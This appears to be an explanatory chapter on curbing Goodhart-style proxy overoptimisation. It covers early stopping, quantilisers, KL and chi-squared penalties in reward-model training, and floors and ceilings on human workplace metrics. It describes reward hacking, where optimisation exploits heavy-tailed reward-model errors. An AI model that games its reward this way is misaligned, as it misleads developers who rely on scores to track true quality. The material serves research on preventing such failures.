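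Karwowski and colleagues ran their experiments in many small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of states. The goal rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. They made the proxies by blending the true reward with a randomly chosen one, and the figure depends on that method, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. The stopping rule prevented every fall. But it stops as soon as any goal within the assumed angle could suffer, even if the actual goal would have kept improving, and on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of world. The researchers acknowledge that stopping early can be worse than not stopping at all, and recommend the method when avoiding a decline is essential.

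Developers can estimate the angle by checking some behaviour against an expensive measure, such as expert judgement. They could also track that measure directly and stop optimising when it peaks. In the 2026 experiment with written checklists, stopping near step 240 would have kept the medical score about three points above its later average. This wouldn't always work. Khalaf and colleagues' 2025 analysis showed that true quality can also fall before it rises, and a developer who stopped at the first decline would then miss the improvement.

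Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that anyone can find the turning point in advance for general-purpose AI. They argue that developers can't express the whole goal mathematically, so they can't know how the gap between proxy and goal behaves at extreme scores. They therefore recommend limiting optimisation on principle, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity. They support their claim that severe failure is the plausible default with argument, not experiments. Their recommendation also leaves the size of the safety margin undecided, because developers can't measure their distance from a turning point they can't locate.

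### Choosing at random from the best tenth

A designer can also keep a search from always choosing the highest-scoring option, instead of stopping it early. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Jessica Taylor's proposal for such a method, called a quantiliser. Its example is a system whose objective is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

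Suppose experienced traders have written 1,000 plans. One would cause a crash costing £1 billion, but nobody knows which. Choosing a plan at random has an expected crash cost of £1 million, which we assume is acceptable. A quantiliser ranks the plans by predicted profit and chooses at random from the top 100. If the dangerous plan is among them, its chance of being chosen rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the expected cost rises to £10 million. A system that always chose the top-ranked plan might choose the dangerous one every time.

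The same reasoning applies to any hidden cost that can't be negative. Choosing at random from the best tenth makes each plan at most ten times as likely, so it raises the expected cost at most tenfold. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chosen plan will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.2 for the best of 1,000, so the designer gives up nearly half the gain in predicted profit. Best-of-n sampling with ten answers has the same tenfold limit but averages only 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

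The limit is reassuring only if the original plans are safe enough. If a plan chosen at random already had an expected cost of £100 million, the limit would allow an expected cost of £1 billion, which would be intolerable. The limit also holds only when the system chooses among whole plans. If it instead chose from the best tenth at each of three successive steps, a particular sequence could become 1,000 times as likely.

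The cutoff of a tenth is also arbitrary. In the earlier example of a funder choosing scientists by citations, with a power-law discrepancy, a random choice from the top tenth would find a good scientist about 76 per cent of the time. A random choice from the top 56 per cent would find one 90 per cent of the time. To find the best fraction, the funder would have to know how the discrepancy behaves among the highest scores.

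### Penalising drift from trusted behaviour

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is the KL divergence from the original model, multiplied by a coefficient β. They do this to prevent extremal failure by keeping the answers similar to those on which the reward model was accurate.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the error in the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the original model's rewards exceed x with probability 1/x³ and average 1.5, and that the extreme ones are due to error. A new model answers as the original does except in a few cases, when it gives answers with extreme rewards. The table compares three such models and includes the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ.

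| Share of answers changed | Minimum reward of changed answers | Average reward | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 16.5 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0024 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 million | 16.5 | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

As errors become rarer and more extreme, the KL penalty for reaching the same average reward shrinks towards zero. Almost all the answers stay the same, so true quality barely changes. This can't happen with a light-tailed reward. If the rewards followed a bell curve, a KL divergence of 0.0024 could raise the average by at most 0.07 standard deviations.

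The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues searched for inputs that would score extremely highly on a seven-billion-parameter reward model. If a language model used the best one they found 1 per cent of the time, its KL divergence would be 13.35, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This fits their other evidence that current reward models are light-tailed. Developers can also rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but then they can't distinguish between answers above the cap.

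*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends penalising the χ² divergence instead, measured over the situations an agent reaches rather than over its choice of actions. In the table, the χ² penalty grows as the errors become rarer and more extreme. In general, the average of any quantity can change by at most its original standard deviation times the square root of the χ² divergence.

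This leads to a guarantee about the goal. Suppose reward and goal have a correlation of r under the trusted behaviour, and measure both in standard deviations. The goal can then be split into r times the reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the reward. Applying the limit to the remainder gives

gain in goal ≥ r × (gain in reward) − √(1 − r²) × √χ²

If the correlation r between the reward and the goal is 0.8 and the reward rises by 1.8, the goal must rise by at least 0.24 when the χ² divergence is 4. When the divergence is 9, the lower limit is −0.36, so the goal might fall. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind and note that a higher correlation allows a weaker penalty. A developer can estimate r by measuring the true goal on a sample of trusted behaviour.

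The situations an agent reaches matter because one action can have lasting effects. Suppose a trusted robot and a new robot each make 1,000 moves and pass a door on the first. The trusted robot goes through the door 1 per cent of the time and then stays in the room behind it. The new robot always goes through, but otherwise acts as the trusted one would in the same place. Averaged over all the new robot's moves, the KL divergence between their actions is only about 0.005. Yet the new robot spends nearly all its time in a room that the trusted one rarely enters, so the χ² divergence between the places they visit is about 99.

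Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. In the traffic simulation, average speed was the proxy for commuting time, because the two are correlated when people drive normally. Penalties based on visited situations gave better results on the true goal in all the environments. Penalties based on actions were hard to tune in some of them, since a setting that prevented failure could also prevent improvement. Kwa and colleagues' argument also applies to a KL penalty on visited situations, so switching from actions to visited situations isn't enough if errors are heavy-tailed.

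Developers must train another network to estimate the divergence, which takes more compute and adds another source of error. They also need good behaviour to start from, because a penalty that keeps an agent near a mediocre starting point can prevent useful discoveries, just as a frozen teacher made majority-vote training less effective.

### A floor and a ceiling

Manheim suggests setting a standard for some measures and giving no reward for exceeding it. Salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a fixed number of sales have less reason to steal credit or pester customers than those whose bonus grows with each sale. Too little or too much consistency can be bad, so a standard for it may need a maximum as well as a minimum.

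The nursery's managers could treat any punctuality score between 60 and 85 per cent as equally good. A leader whose room scored 84 would then gain nothing by clearing away a half-built tower. The managers chose punctuality after comparing rooms within this range, so they could set these limits without a new measure of development. These limits would prevent some extremal failures by keeping rooms within the observed range. The managers still wouldn't know whether punctuality causes good care or whether every score within the range is equally good.

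To find better limits, the managers would have to assess children's development in some rooms at several levels of punctuality, preferably after assigning the levels at random. They wouldn't have to assess every room or find the best level exactly. Suppose development is 100 − (p − 75)²/10, where p is the punctuality score. A room 5 points from the best level loses only 2.5 points of development, but one 20 points away loses 40. Small mistakes about the limits would therefore be hard to detect but do little harm, as with the sixth hour of routine in the care home.

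Research on coordination between infants and carers suggests that one range may not suit everyone. People can also satisfy a range without serving its purpose. A leader whose room scored 90 per cent could start a few snacks six minutes late, which would lower the score without giving any child more time to finish a game. A ceiling can also become a target. Manheim cites the maximum working hours for airline crews. Airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible, so some crews may have worked more than before. A floor can encourage complacency, as in climate schemes whose emission targets were too easy and gave countries no reason to do more once they had met them.

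### Judgement and weaker incentives

An observer can see that a teacher left the script because the students were confused, which a fidelity score can't show. Manheim recommends combining such judgements with numbers. For example, programmers who rate one another's work can penalise code written quickly but badly, whereas a count of finished lines would reward it. Judgement is therefore most useful when experts can recognise good work but can't easily define it in advance.

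Human assessment has its own drawbacks. Staff can flatter their assessors or try to look busy, and they may undermine colleagues if only a few can get a good rating. The assessments also take time from other work. Using several assessors helps with individual mistakes but, by the same formula that applies to averaging measures, doesn't remove a bias they all share. If every assessor prefers a quiet classroom, adding more of them won't help a noisy one where pupils are learning.

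Weaker incentives give people less reason to game any measure, but they can also reduce effort. Suppose a bonus of size b improves care by 4b, while the gaming it encourages reduces it by b². Each increase in the bonus then adds the same benefit but more harm than the last, because staff use the least harmful tricks first.

| Size of bonus | Improvement in care | Cost of gaming | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
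| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | −5 |

A moderate bonus is best here, and abolishing it would lose 4 points because staff would put in less effort. Managers rarely know these numbers, but they can estimate the likely direction of each effect. A bonus will do less to motivate staff who already care about the goal, and staff who can easily alter their own records will find more ways to game it. Manheim cites research in which giving civil servants more autonomy worked better than monitoring them closely. He adds that explicit rewards may attract people less suited to the work.

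Managers can also keep a measure without attaching a reward to it. They might use scores to find skilled staff who could help those who are struggling, or treat an unusual score as a reason to investigate. Manheim compares such a score to an odd noise from a car engine, which shows that there is a fault but rarely identifies it. If a nursery room's punctuality suddenly fell from 85 to 60 per cent, a manager who visited might find a staff shortage or a new child who needs more time.

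It is hard to keep a score free of rewards for long. British schools use a short phonics check that researchers developed to find young children at risk of reading problems. According to Manheim, the check soon became a way of grading teachers and schools. If a nursery abolished its punctuality bonus but kept publishing the scores, parents could begin choosing rooms by them, and high scores would be rewarded again.
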